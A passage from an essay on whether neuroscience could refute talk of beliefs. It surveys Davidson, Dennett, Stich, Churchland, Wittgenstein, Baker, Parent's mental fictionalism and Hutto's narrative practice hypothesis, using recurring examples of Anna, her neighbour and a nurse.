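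If this is right, the neighbour can talk about beliefs without positing them. But Gordon admits that his account needs further work, and Stich and Nichols are not sure they understand it. For example, it is unclear whom we should simulate when someone says that at least one person in the building believes Dewey won. Ascent routines also seem to work less well for desires, since Anna cannot tell whether she wants rain by considering whether it is raining.

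Gordon also has to say when a remark about Anna's beliefs is true. If the remark is only an invitation to pretend, it can be neither true nor false, so it is not a fact that Anna thinks someone is knocking. If the remark is true when the pretence fits Anna, he must say what in her the pretence has to fit. Eliminativists can hardly deny that it often fits her behaviour. But if it must also fit the reasoning in her head, neuroscientists might discover that she does not reason that way.

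## Do norms of rationality protect belief from refutation?

Interpretivists hold that when Anna's neighbour says she thinks someone is knocking, his remark can be true simply because it makes sense of what she does. Many of them add that making sense of people involves finding them fairly rational. Explaining why a stone falls doesn't involve finding it rational, so these interpretivists doubt that any discovery about the brain could contradict talk of beliefs. The argument comes mainly from the American philosopher Donald Davidson.

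### Davidson's argument

Davidson begins *Mental Events* (1970) by noting that behaviourists failed to define each belief by the behaviour it produces. Suppose they say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers yes when asked whether there is. That works only if he understands English, notices the question and means to answer it. Each of these conditions mentions another mental state, and every attempt to repair the definition adds more. So anyone who ascribes one belief to the man must also ascribe to him many other beliefs, desires and intentions.

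These states also have to fit together. Davidson asks how someone could interpret a speaker without already knowing what the speaker's words mean or what he believes, a task he calls radical interpretation. Suppose Anna looks through the peephole at a courier and says "It's a badger". She may be using the word in the usual way and have a very odd belief, or she may have an ordinary belief and be using the word oddly, perhaps for anyone who pesters people at home. Her remark fits both readings because what people say depends on both what they believe and what they mean.

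She then opens the door, signs for a parcel and thanks the courier. If she uses "badger" normally, she must also believe that badgers deliver parcels and want signatures. Her neighbour could keep attributing strange beliefs to her to fit whatever she did. But if she turned out to think that badgers wear shoes, drive vans and have no fur, it would be unclear why her beliefs should count as being about badgers. If she instead uses the word oddly, she has made no mistake.

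The neighbour therefore has to favour interpretations that make Anna largely consistent and right about the world. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, though Davidson says that interpreters follow it because they must, not out of generosity. Anna can be wrong about badgers only if she is right about enough other things for her mistaken belief to be about badgers.

Consistency is thus a constitutive norm, a standard that a state must roughly meet to count as a belief at all. Davidson compares it with a principle about length, where L(x, y) means that x is longer than y:

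L(x, y) & L(y, z) → L(x, z)

If someone reported three sticks that broke this rule, we would suspect that the sticks had stretched or that the test was faulty. If such reports were common and nothing explained them, nobody could assign lengths to sticks.

The example shows that physicists rely on constitutive principles too, so Davidson's argument depends on a difference between their principles and the interpreter's. Interpreters choose between accounts of a person's beliefs partly by asking which makes her more reasonable, but physicists do not choose between descriptions of a rock this way. As Davidson put it in a later paper, the conditions of consistency and rationality have no echo in physical theory. Interpreters also never have all the evidence, so they must always be ready to revise their account of someone's beliefs if a different one would make better sense of her. He concludes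 that no strict laws, meaning laws without exceptions or escape clauses, link mental states to brain states.

Suppose neuroscientists find a pattern of activity in the brain of everyone they test who believes that it is raining. Their scanner then shows this pattern in Anna's brain, but she says it is dry, leaves her umbrella at home and hangs out her washing. If the correlation were a strict law, she would have to believe that it was raining. Most people would say the scientists had found an exception. Davidson accepts that rough correlations exist and can support predictions, but he thinks nobody could turn them into strict laws while still judging what people believe by what makes sense of their words and actions.

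Chemists, however, came to trust hidden structure over appearances when they tested for gold. Someone who thinks belief is a kind of brain state might want to trust the scanner in the same way. Davidson would reply that this changes the subject from belief to something else. Yet he admits there is no clear line between changing the subject and saying something new about the old one, so it is hard to see how he can rule out trusting the scanner in advance.

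Jaegwon Kim tried to make the argument more exact. He takes it to be necessarily true that anyone who believes that p, and that p entails q, believes that q. Let M₁ stand for having those two beliefs and M₂ for having the belief that q, and suppose strict laws link them to the brain states P₁ and P₂:

M₁ ↔ P₁, P₁ → P₂ and P₂ ↔ M₂ together imply M₁ → M₂

The physical law P₁ → P₂ could have been different, so a requirement of reason would depend on an accident of physiology. Kim concludes that there can be no strict laws linking mind and brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* objects that Davidson also denies that beliefs follow strict laws among themselves, so the false assumption might equally be M₁ → M₂. The objection seems right, since people sometimes fail to draw obvious conclusions.

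Davidson thinks that mental events are physical events. If Anna notices a knock and this causes her legs to move, he thinks some strict law must cover the two events. That law can't mention noticing, so it must be a physical law, and her noticing must be a physical event. Davidson calls this position anomalous monism.

Davidson's position weakens one of the eliminativists' complaints. Churchland argues that folk psychology is weakest in its connection to the rest of science, because its categories have no visible prospect of reducing to those of biology or neuroscience. If Davidson is right, we should expect no such reduction even if every belief is physical and folk psychology is true. His view also explains why nobody can complete the escape clauses in Churchland's laws, because the exceptions include strokes and bee stings, which a psychology of reasons does not cover.

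### Do reasons explain in a different way?

In a 1985 paper on Davidson, John McDowell contrasted two kinds of explanation. A biologist can explain why a moth flew into a lamp by showing that moths generally do this in such conditions. Someone who explains Anna's walk to the door by her reasons shows that it was, at least roughly, what she rationally ought to have done given her beliefs and desires. McDowell thinks the concepts of belief and desire properly belong in this second kind of explanation. If so, Churchland was wrong to assume that Anna's belief explains her walk only because of a law about how people generally behave.

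McDowell's contrast seems real. If the neighbour learned that everyone in the building goes to the peephole at noon, he could predict that Anna would go too, without having any idea why.

But a reason can justify an action without being why someone did it. Anna might want to know who is knocking, and also want the coat that hangs by the door. Either desire would make it sensible to go to the door, but perhaps only one moved her. Davidson argued in the 1960s that we need the idea of a cause to explain this difference. He later showed that a reason can cause what someone does without being the reason they acted on. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the man sharing his rope and believes that jiggling it would achieve this. These thoughts unnerve him so much that he jiggles the rope by accident.

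McDowell can accept that reasons are causes and still deny that they explain through laws. But anyone who accepts that reasons are causes and explains Anna's walk by her reasons is claiming that those reasons caused it. That claim could be false even if her walk was entirely reasonable.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett turned the idea that believers are rational into a method of prediction. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considers how to predict a chess-playing computer's next move. One could calculate it from the physics of the circuits, but this would take far too long. Someone who knew the program could work out what the computer was designed to do. An ordinary opponent instead looks for the best move and expects the computer to play it. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what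 it ought to do, given its beliefs and goals. Anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict this way is an intentional system.

Anna's neighbour can do the same. He credits her with the beliefs she ought to have, given what she has seen and heard, and the desires she ought to have, given her needs. He then expects her to act rationally on them. As in Heal's co-cognition, he relies on rational links between thoughts, but he does not have to think Anna's thoughts himself.

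The stance involves no assumptions about how the thing works inside. Dennett imagines a woman, Mary, and two robots that act as she does. Ruth's inner processes copy Mary's, while Sally runs a quite different program. He thinks we can predict all three equally well by ascribing the same beliefs to them. If being predictable in this way is enough for having beliefs, hardly anything scientists found inside people's heads could show that people have none. Dennett valued this result because he thought nobody could be responsible for anything without beliefs and desires.

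Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprint of an essay from the early 1980s, objects that ordinary people are not the ideal reasoners this method requires. Suppose a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little in change. She will probably assume that he is not very good at sums yet, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat. But an ideally rational boy would believe everything that followed from his other beliefs, including the right answer to the sum. Someone who insisted on treating him as ideally rational would therefore have to attribute to him a strange belief about coins or a dishonest motive. In a similar case, an astronaut sets his controls wrongly because he forgets to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he has seen through his window. Nobody finds this explanation incoherent.

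Dennett sometimes tried to show that such failures are rare or hard to describe. He suggested that natural selection would have made creatures mostly rational, with mostly true beliefs. Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs, whether or not they are true. An animal that avoids every food similar to one that once made it ill will form many false beliefs, but it may well outlive a more careful reasoner.

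At other times, Dennett was willing to relax the ideal to allow for limited memory and imperfect reasoning. He worried that specifying how much error to permit would be like adding a rule to chess that allowed a few illegal moves. Still, he later accepted that people correct their idealised predictions using what they have learned about one another's habits. This accounts for the boy at the lemonade stand, but it requires the customer to know what sort of sums children get wrong, which is empirical knowledge and could be mistaken.

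Stich thinks people judge others by comparison with themselves, not with an ideal. He imagines Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. The light flashes, and Otto gives no order. He admits that he saw it and remembered the instruction, but says it never occurred to him to act. Hardly anyone would believe him, and most people would look for a hidden motive. Another employee, Oscar, fails to halt a dangerous operation because he does not see what follows from his data. No one could have seen it until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later, and people readily accept Oscar's excuse. Both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what they knew, but we can imagine ourselves only in Oscar's position.

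This describes everyday judgements better than an ideal of rationality does. It is less attractive as an account of having beliefs, because a Martian who made many mistakes, all different from ours, might have beliefs by Martian standards but not by ours.

### Churchland's reply

Churchland denies that folk psychology is essentially normative. He points out that its laws involve logic in the same way that the gas law involves arithmetic. For a gas with pressure P, volume V and quantity μ, the temperature is PV/μR, where R is a constant. Nobody concludes that a gas ought to obey this law in the way that people ought to be reasonable. Churchland thinks a norm comes in only because we value most of the patterns folk psychology describes.

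Churchland adds that we do not value all the patterns folk psychology describes. Someone who wanted something with all his heart and learns that he can't have it will be shattered unless he is unusually strong, but few would say that he ought to be shattered. The laws of folk psychology also credit people with only minimal, not ideal, rationality. Churchland expects a better science of the mind to bring its own standards of good thinking.

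The comparison with gases is less close than he suggests. Suppose the gas law predicts a temperature of 300 kelvin and a reliable thermometer reads 310. The gas has then departed from the law. Now suppose the neighbour is sure that Anna believes both that couriers come only on Tuesdays and that a courier has just come, but she denies that it is Tuesday. He has no independent way to measure her beliefs, as a thermometer measures temperature. He will probably wonder whether he was wrong about one of the two beliefs, and perhaps she took the caller for a friend in uniform. He uses the norm to work out what she believes before he can test any law about beliefs, so the norm cannot be something people add afterwards because they like the pattern.

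Churchland could answer that scientists once had much the same trouble with thermometers, which they could check only by assuming something about how liquids or gases expand with heat. This reply is fair, and Davidson's own example of length supports it. It suggests that folk psychology may be an empirical theory even if some of its principles are constitutive.

Churchland is also right that a false theory can carry norms. Medieval physicians thought that good health was a proper balance of four humours, and used this theory to judge how a patient's body ought to be. The humours did not exist, even though everyone valued their balance.

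### How much irrationality can a believer survive?

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman told students about a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second description. It cannot be the more probable one, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

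P(A & B) ≤ P(A)

Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

A charitable interpreter might treat the students' answers like Anna's remark about the badger. Perhaps they took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she was a bank teller and not a feminist, and had no odd belief about probability. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing that description to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was active in the feminist movement. Of the students who saw this wording, 57% still chose the conjunction, so misreading probably explains only part of the result.

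Later experiments showed that the error depends a good deal on how researchers ask the question. In 1988 Klaus Fiedler asked people how many out of 100 people who fitted Linda's description were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers. Only 22% made the mistake, compared with 91% of those who ranked the descriptions by probability. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin repeated the original comparison in 2010. Among people who answered alone, 58% were wrong when they were not paid, and 33% were wrong when a right answer earned them a small sum. Among groups of three who discussed the question and were offered the same payment, about 10% were wrong.

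These results support Davidson in one respect. To show that the students had committed a fallacy, the experimenters had to assume that they understood the description, knew what a bank teller was and were trying to answer the question, so they had to treat the students as rational about nearly everything except probability. Davidson says only that too much confusion would leave nothing to be confused about, so his view allows for errors like this one.

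But if believers had to obey the laws of probability, most of the students would have had no beliefs about Linda, which is absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of the principle of charity. In the stronger version, an interpreter should find as much truth and consistency in people as possible, while in the weaker one, which Richard Grandy proposed in 1973, she should only avoid attributing errors she cannot explain. The students' error is easy to explain, because Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller. The weaker version is therefore much more plausible.

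It is less clear that the weaker version supports Davidson's conclusion about laws. Jackman, in *Belief, Rationality and Psychophysical Laws*, argues that Davidson's case seems plausible only because it blurs different ideas of what the norm is, and that no consistent version would support his conclusion. A pocket calculator has to get most sums right to count as adding, so adding has a constitutive norm too. Yet engineers can say exactly which circuits in a given calculator do the adding, and why they fail when the battery runs low. Davidson's defenders can reply that the rules of addition fit on a page, whereas nobody could write down what it would be reasonable to believe in every situation. This is a good reply, but it depends on how hard reasonableness is to state, and the mere existence of a norm would not be enough.

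No experiment could establish exactly how irrational someone can be and still have beliefs, because neither version of the principle of charity gives a precise limit. People who get change wrong or fail the Linda problem clearly still have beliefs. If someone's words and actions fitted no pattern for long enough, her neighbours would eventually stop saying that she believed anything in particular, but they would probably disagree about when.

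### Does anyone have to meet the norm?

Even if Davidson's norm guarantees that anyone who has beliefs is fairly rational, it cannot guarantee that anyone has beliefs. Similarly, a true prophet by definition never makes a false prediction, so no historian could catch one in an error, but there may never have been any true prophets. Eliminativists can accept that beliefs would have to be largely consistent and true, and still deny that anything in people meets this standard.

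A defender of belief needs evidence that people meet the norm. If the norm concerns only what people say and do, there is plenty, because Anna goes to the door when someone knocks and takes an umbrella when it rains. But Dennett conceded that behaviour may not be enough. He imagined discovering that some apparent people were puppets that Martians controlled from a distance. They would be as easy to predict as anyone else, yet Stich points out that we would not credit them with beliefs. Whether someone has beliefs must therefore depend at least a little on what goes on inside them.

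Davidson's argument doesn't exclude evidence of this kind. A surgeon who found a Martian receiver in a patient's head could doubt that the patient had beliefs without having a strict law linking brains to beliefs. Davidson also accepts that two events exactly alike physically must be alike mentally. The physical facts would then settle whether Anna has beliefs, even if nobody could state a law connecting those facts to beliefs.

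How safe belief is from refutation by neuroscience therefore depends on what the norm requires. If it requires only sensible behaviour that nobody else controls, neuroscientists are very unlikely to find that people fail to meet it. But if Anna's reasons must also have caused her behaviour, as Davidson thinks, she could behave sensibly and still fail to meet it.

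## Is talk of beliefs a practice rather than a hypothesis?

When Anna says "I think it's raining", her neighbour picks up his umbrella. He has learned something about the weather and probably hasn't considered the state of her mind. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought philosophers misunderstand belief because they neglect ordinary exchanges like this one. They assume the word "belief" names something inside the speaker, and then wonder what it could be. If Wittgenstein was right, talking about beliefs is more like promising or greeting than like putting forward a hypothesis, and it is hard to see how a discovery about the brain could refute it.

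### What people do when they say "I believe"

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) discusses a puzzle G. E. Moore noticed. It can be raining when Anna doesn't believe it is, so "It's raining and I don't believe it" could be true of her. She can't sensibly say this at the time, but the next day she can easily say "It was raining and I didn't believe it".

*Moore's Paradox and First-Person Authority* explains why such cases are awkward for anyone who thinks that "I believe it's raining" simply describes the speaker's mind. On that view, Anna's mind and the weather are separate subjects, so she should be able to say "I believe it's raining, and it isn't" as easily as "I have a headache, and it isn't raining". But when she says the first, she seems to contradict herself. Wittgenstein thinks this is because people use "I believe it's going to rain" much as they use "It's going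 to rain". He adds that people can mistrust their own senses but not their own beliefs.

Freitag, in *Wittgenstein on “I believe”*, develops this idea by comparing "I believe" with "I promise". The philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that someone who says "I promise to come" is making a promise, not reporting one. Freitag thinks that "I believe it's raining" likewise expresses a belief about the weather rather than reporting a fact about the speaker. People usually express such beliefs only when they want to tell someone about the weather, so the remark also works as a cautious assertion that it is raining.

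If this is right, most remarks that begin "I believe" do not apply a theory to the speaker, as Garfield said of "I believe that snow is white". But Freitag notes that the comparison with promising is imperfect, because saying "I promise" is enough to make a promise, while saying "I believe" is not enough to create a belief. Like Austin, he allows that people can express states they don't have, as liars do. An eliminativist can therefore accept his account of what Anna does when she says "I believe" and still deny that she believes anything.

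The account also leaves out many uses of "believe". When Anna says "If I believe it's raining, I take an umbrella", she is neither expressing a belief nor saying that it is raining. Freitag answers that "I believe" is ambiguous, and that in unusual cases it reports on the speaker. The neighbour's remark that Anna thinks it's raining is also a report, and eliminativists can apply their argument to remarks like his.

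### How people tell what others believe

When we say that someone else is in a mental state, Wittgenstein asks what counts as a criterion for being in that state. When he sat down on a chair, he says, he of course believed it would bear him, but it never occurred to him that it might collapse. If someone believes an unproved theorem, he thinks we should look at what the belief leads that person to do, such as search for a proof. Wittgenstein allows that a dog can believe its master is at the door, but doubts that it can believe its master will come the day after tomorrow. Presumably nothing a dog does would count as expecting someone on a particular day.

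He describes how people might learn to talk about dreams. Some people wake up and tell of things that did not happen, and others teach them to begin these stories with "I dreamt". Nobody first checks whether any images passed through their minds during the night. Children could learn to talk about beliefs in a similar way, by hearing what adults say when someone looks in the wrong cupboard or waits for a bus that has already gone.

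Whether someone is hoping for something depends on their circumstances as well as their behaviour. Wittgenstein imagines sitting in his room and hoping that someone will bring him money. If we could cut one minute of this out of its surroundings, he suggests, what happened in that minute would no longer be hope, and in other surroundings there might be no such thing as money. This shows that an event in his head cannot be a hope for money all by itself, but it leaves open whether the hope also requires one. Similarly, a banknote is money only because of how people treat it, but it is still a physical object in someone's wallet.

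Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), described a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater is ready to say so and to agree when others say so, skates warily, warns other people and imagines accidents. Ryle thought that explaining the skater's caution by this belief is like explaining that a glass broke because it was brittle. Brittleness is not a separate event inside the glass just before it breaks.

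The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker apply Wittgenstein's ideas to brain research. According to *Do Brains Think?*, they hold that behaviour supplies the logical criteria for mental concepts, and that only a person can satisfy these criteria. Schaal (2005) reports in *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience* that they accuse neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", ascribing to the brain what makes sense only of a whole animal. They also deny that everyday psychology is a theory. If they are right, failing to find beliefs in a person's brain should worry us no more than failing to find a car's speed in its engine.

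Hilary Putnam raised a serious difficulty for such views in the 1960s. Doctors once recognised polio only by its symptoms, but after the discovery of the virus they could say that someone with all the symptoms had never had polio. So people can apply a word on the basis of outward signs and still use it to refer to whatever causes those signs. A follower of Wittgenstein can reply that doctors always assumed the symptoms had an underlying cause, whereas the neighbour assumes nothing of the kind when he talks about Anna's beliefs. But the claim about the neighbour needs evidence, since people who have never read philosophy also wonder what is going on in someone's head.

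Wittgenstein makes a different point about regarding someone as having a mind. "I am not of the opinion that he has a soul," he writes about a friend. His attitude towards the friend is an attitude towards a soul, and it isn't based on evidence. If Anna slips on the ice, her neighbour helps her up without first concluding that she has a mind. This seems true and counts against Churchland's suggestion that belief in other minds is an explanatory hypothesis. But the neighbour's view that Anna thinks someone is knocking is an opinion, and he would give it up if he learned that she was wearing earplugs. Attitudes can be misplaced too, which is why someone who apologises to a waxwork will feel foolish even if they had formed no opinion about its mind.

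### The many uses of belief talk

Kathleen Wilkes and Barbara Hannan objected that eliminativists ignore most of what people do with the everyday vocabulary of the mind. R. A. Sharpe likewise denied that this vocabulary is an early scientific theory about an inner mechanism. People can say "I thought you'd left" to apologize, or "She believes in you" to encourage someone, without explaining or predicting anything.

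Churchland replied in 1993 that his critics were right about these uses but had a "cartoonish" idea of what theories are. Electronics engineers routinely use circuit theory to design radios, and carpenters use geometry. He said that learning a theory means acquiring skills, such as noticing, classifying and building things, more than memorising doctrines.

Van der Burg and Eardley answer that skilful people need not have a theory, even though people with a theory often become skilful. A jazz musician may improvise well without learning any theory. An immune system that has fought off an infection also does better next time, but it has learned a theory about germs only on a loose definition of "theory". This is a good reason not to infer a theory from skill alone. But Churchland was answering people who inferred that belief talk is not a theory because it has many uses, and his examples are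 enough to show that this inference fails too.

Van der Burg and Eardley think that folk psychology is more like a collection of technologies than a single theory. People might one day stop using it, but a better theory from neuroscience would not be enough to make them stop. Van der Burg and Eardley point out that Einstein's physics did not displace Newton's way of talking. If they are right, the disappearance of belief talk would not show that eliminativism is true. People can abandon a technology that works, as they did when they replaced sundials with more convenient clocks.

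### Practices that depend on a mistake

Eliminativists can grant that belief talk is a practice and reply that a practice can depend on a false assumption. In medieval Europe, for example, a court might make an accused man carry a red-hot iron and have a priest examine his hand a few days later. If the wound had festered, the court found him guilty. The ordeal was not a theory, and it was useful in some ways, such as ending disputes that no witness could settle. But it could reveal guilt only if God protected the innocent from infection. Similarly, astrologers give advice and comfort, and they can calculate a horoscope correctly, but nobody can learn about their own character from it if the planets don't influence character.

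Wittgenstein considered a similar objection. In his example, a nurse tells a doctor that a patient is groaning, and they decide to give him more painkillers without asking whether his groans are genuine. The objection is that they tacitly presuppose that the groans are genuine. Wittgenstein suggests that a presupposition implies a doubt, and that they may have no doubt at all. He may be right about what goes through the nurse's mind. But in the sense that matters here, a practice presupposes whatever has to be true for it to do what people rely on it to do. Trial by ordeal presupposed in this sense that God existed, even though many of the judges who ordered ordeals presumably had no doubts about it.

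Promising doesn't presuppose much. If Anna promises to take in her neighbour's parcel, the promise binds her even if she never intended to keep it. She must understand what she is saying, and promises would be useless if people hardly ever kept them. Van der Burg and Eardley remark that a promise is often the best reason to expect someone to turn up, and that people tolerate many broken promises. Brain research is unlikely to show that promises make no difference to what people do.

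Testimony requires more, because when a witness says that a van went through a red light, the jury relies on a link between what she says and what happened in front of her. Scientists can test for that link. Elizabeth Loftus and other psychologists found that leading questions can change what witnesses remember. This was a reason to question witnesses differently, but not to stop listening to them. If the van stopped, the jury may also have to decide whether the witness lied or made an honest mistake, which depends on what she believed.

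Among the practices that involve talk of beliefs, blame depends most on what people actually believe and want. Suppose a nurse injects a patient with a fatal drug. She may have thought it was harmless, or she may have meant to kill him, and her hands might move in exactly the same way in either case. If there were no difference between the two cases, it would be unjust to punish her for murder. Churchland expects people to keep caring about such things. The lecture notes *PHL471* quote him as saying that a mature neuroscience will put "our normative concerns" on a more revealing footing. But he would need to explain how anyone could tell the murder from the accident without mentioning what the nurse believed or wanted.

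### Baker's practical realism

Lynne Rudder Baker, in *Explaining Attitudes* (1995), gives an account of how the two nurses could differ. On her view, which she calls practical realism, beliefs are states of whole persons. She rejects the assumption, common to eliminativists and many of their opponents, that beliefs must be brain states if they exist at all. Whether the nurse believed the drug was harmless depends on what she would have done, said and thought in various circumstances. If she did believe it, she would have put the syringe down as soon as a colleague read the label aloud.

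The nurse could not have beliefs without a working brain, but no particular state of her brain has to be her belief that the drug was harmless. Similarly, a company cannot be solvent without bank accounts and customers, but none of these is its solvency. Baker also thinks that beliefs really explain what people do. The nurse would not have injected the drug if she had not believed it was harmless, and in everyday life people want that kind of fact from an explanation.

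Baker's account is less clear about Davidson's question of which of two reasons moved someone. A doctor who ends a hopeless treatment might want both to spare the patient pain and to inherit the patient's house. If either desire alone would have been enough, he would have ended the treatment even without the other. Baker can look for subtler differences, such as whether he had recently asked about the will. If there are none, she may have to say that the question has no answer, but that would not show that nobody has any motives.

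Dennett's Martian puppets are a harder case for her. What they would do in other circumstances could match what a person would do, so she too needs a further condition, perhaps only that no one else controls the believer.

Belief talk is thus much safer than the ordeal because, on a light-duty account such as Baker's, people plainly meet its requirements. Being a practice does not make it safer, since the ordeal was a practice too. If belief talk instead requires separate inner states with content, as Fodor thinks, then blaming and testifying depend on a claim that neuroscientists could refute, whatever other uses belief talk has. Wittgenstein's observations are some evidence for the light-duty account, because people ascribe beliefs, and withdraw those ascriptions, based on what others say and do. Putnam's polio example shows why this evidence is not conclusive.

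### Keeping the practice but not its truth

Mental fictionalists regard talk of beliefs as a kind of storytelling. They suggest taking the same attitude to it as the many people who enjoy reading their horoscopes without supposing that the planets influence them. On this view, the beliefs themselves may be as fictional as Santa Claus. This differs from narrative accounts, which hold that people learn to explain actions through stories.

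Parent (2024), in *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, works out one version, though he is himself undecided about whether beliefs are a fiction. "Santa Claus wears a red suit" is true if it means that he does so according to folklore, and nobody who says this has to think that Santa exists. Parent does not claim that people already mean their remarks about beliefs in this way. He proposes that eliminativists should, whenever they can't manage without such remarks. Let F be a written-out folk psychology, with whatever additions they like. In those contexts, where "p" is a sentence about beliefs or other such states,

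"p" is true if and only if F ⊢ "p"

The symbol ⊢ means that the sentence on its right follows from F by formal rules, which a computer could apply. Elsewhere the sentence keeps its ordinary meaning, so eliminativists can still say that beliefs do not exist.

Folklore contains no claims about Anna or any other particular person. Parent answers that F can include generalisations, for example that the winner of a contest normally believes he won. Together with an election result, this implies that Joe Biden believes Donald Trump lost. Where F does not settle a question, such as whether a smoker who keeps failing to quit really wants to, eliminativists can add to the story or accept that there is no answer.

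A greater difficulty is that Parent proposes what sentences should mean, while the eliminativism he has in mind rejects meaning along with belief. He replies that a future science may supply a respectable substitute for meaning. But he recognizes that this reply invites the charge that fictionalism is a "parasite" that leaves all the hard work to science and contributes nothing itself.

Parent's answer to the charge starts from an objection by Boghossian. Eliminativists can escape the accusation of refuting themselves by using "true" in a thin sense, in which calling a sentence true is just another way of asserting it. Boghossian objects that neuroscience is then no truer than the remark that a certain comedian is funny, whereas eliminativists want to say that neuroscience describes reality and talk of beliefs does not. Parent thinks his proposal restores this contrast. Someone who says "GABA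 is present at the synapse" reports that a certain chemical is there, but someone who says "Some actions are caused by beliefs" reports, in the contexts Parent has in mind, only that a sentence follows from F.

That is a real difference, but an eliminativist could mark it more simply by asserting that the chemical is there and refusing to assert that there are beliefs. She needs Parent's proposal only if she also wants to call sentences about beliefs true. The proposal does not separate neuroscience from comedy either, unless she treats humour as a fiction too. Parent admits this in reply to a referee, and says he is not much opposed to treating humour that way. Since the proposal also does not explain why people behave as they do, the charge seems largely justified.

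Fictionalism also fits some uses of belief talk better than others. It does little harm to say that, according to the story, Anna thinks someone is knocking. But a judge who said that, according to the story, a nurse was a murderer would have to explain why a story justifies sending her to prison. A fictionalist would presumably point to the facts that make the story apply to her, such as what she said beforehand and what she would have done if the bottle had held something else. Baker thinks such facts are enough for the nurse to have intended to kill. Baker and the fictionalist could agree about everything the nurse did and would have done, and disagree only about whether people who talk about intentions have ever meant more than that.

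## Is explaining people by their reasons a kind of storytelling?

Fictionalists treat talk of beliefs as a story that need not be true. The philosopher Daniel Hutto also thinks people tell stories when they explain actions by reasons, but he thinks these stories can be true. When Anna's neighbour says she went to the peephole because she thought someone was knocking and wanted to know who it was, he is telling a short story about her. In *Folk Psychological Narratives* (2008), Hutto argues that children learn to explain actions this way by hearing such stories and discussing them with adults. He calls this the narrative practice hypothesis.

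### What children learn from Little Red Riding Hood

Babies respond to faces, voices and gestures long before they can follow a story, and Hutto thinks they do so without attributing beliefs to anyone. By about two, children know that people want different things. As their grammar develops, they learn to say what someone thinks. In *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis*, Hutto argues that a child who can do all this may still not understand reasons. She might know that a man likes yoghurt, and separately that he thinks it is healthy. To understand that he eats it for his health, she has to see how this belief combines with a desire to be healthy. Hutto compares a child at this stage to a cook who has the ingredients for a cake but no instructions for mixing them.

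He thinks stories about people who act for reasons provide the instructions. His main example is a summary of "Little Red Riding Hood" by the psychologist Angeline Lillard. The girl hears that her grandmother is ill. She wants to make her feel better and thinks a basket of treats will help, so she carries one through the woods. She finds the wolf in bed and takes it for her grandmother. When she realises her mistake, she is frightened and runs away because she knows wolves can hurt people.

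Little Red Riding Hood's walk through the woods makes sense only if she wants her grandmother to get better and believes that treats will help. If she had thought that treats would make her grandmother worse, the same wish would have led her to leave the basket at home. A child hearing the story knows that the wolf is in the bed, but the girl goes up to it because she thinks her grandmother is there, which shows that people act on what they take to be true. The story also shows that reasons depend on character, because a more suspicious girl might have stayed by the door.

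Hutto stresses that children take an active part in storytelling. An adult reading "Little Red Riding Hood" aloud puts on the wolf's voice, asks why the girl is taking the basket and corrects the child's answer. The child thus practises giving reasons for what people do, with help from someone who already knows how.

### Why does Hutto think that no theory is involved?

Hutto agrees with Lewis that belief and desire have definite roles in a structure. But so do chess pieces, and chess is not a theory. In Hutto's version of Sellars's myth, Jones listens to people explain how they decided what to do until he can recognise the pattern and apply it himself, without having to invent anything.

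Applying the pattern takes more than knowing it. The neighbour may need to know that Anna is nosy, or that someone burgled her last month. Churchland's laws cover such things with clauses like "barring distraction, etc.", and Hutto complains that theory-theorists never explain how anyone learns what the "etc." includes. He thinks children learn it from stories, which show many characters in many situations. He also mentions autistic people who have worked out explicit rules for understanding others. One of them, Temple Grandin, still compares herself to an anthropologist on Mars. Her case suggests that explicit rules are not enough for the ordinary skill, but a theory-theorist can say that most people rely on tacit ones.

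Hutto argues that children can easily find the pattern because it remains visible even if we replace the mental verbs with neutral symbols, as in "The girl Xs that her grandmother feel better, Ys that treats will help, and takes her some treats." He adds that simple neural networks have learned harder grammatical patterns from examples alone.

But this is almost exactly how Lewis extracted a theory from the platitudes. If a child learns to expect that anyone who Xs an outcome, and Ys that an act will bring it about, will do that act, the child seems to have learned one of Churchland's laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Søren Overgaard and John Michael similarly object that Hutto has to assume that children acquire a theory of mind from stories, and not just practical know-how.

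Hutto answers that children learn to use a framework instead of learning generalisations about what people do. The comparison with chess supports him only in part. Bishops move diagonally because players have agreed that they do, so nobody could discover that they really move some other way. Nobody has agreed, however, that girls who want to help will set off with a basket. A norm applies here too, since a girl who says she wants to help and then does nothing will have to explain herself. But the neighbour also uses the pattern to say what actually motivated Anna, and he could be wrong about that.

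Like the other accounts of how children acquire folk psychology, the narrative practice hypothesis could be right even if eliminativists are right about beliefs.

Hutto has another reason for denying that folk psychology is like a scientific theory. He thinks the neighbour can best find out why Anna went to the door by asking her. People guess at one another's reasons mostly when they can't ask, and they often guess wrong. If so, it is unfair to judge folk psychology mainly by how well it predicts what strangers will do. But people's own stories can be wrong too, as with the shoppers who preferred the right-hand garment and were sure that its position had not influenced them.

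### Do stories help children understand minds?

Hutto admits that he has no precise figures for how many suitable stories children hear. Tollefsen, in her review of *Folk Psychological Narratives*, doubts that most children have adults who regularly read to them and discuss characters' reasons. She also found that her own children's books seldom say why Curious George does anything. A larger survey was more encouraging for Hutto. In 2000 Jennifer Dyer, Marilyn Shatz and Wellman reported that 90 storybooks for young children referred to a mental state about once every three sentences.

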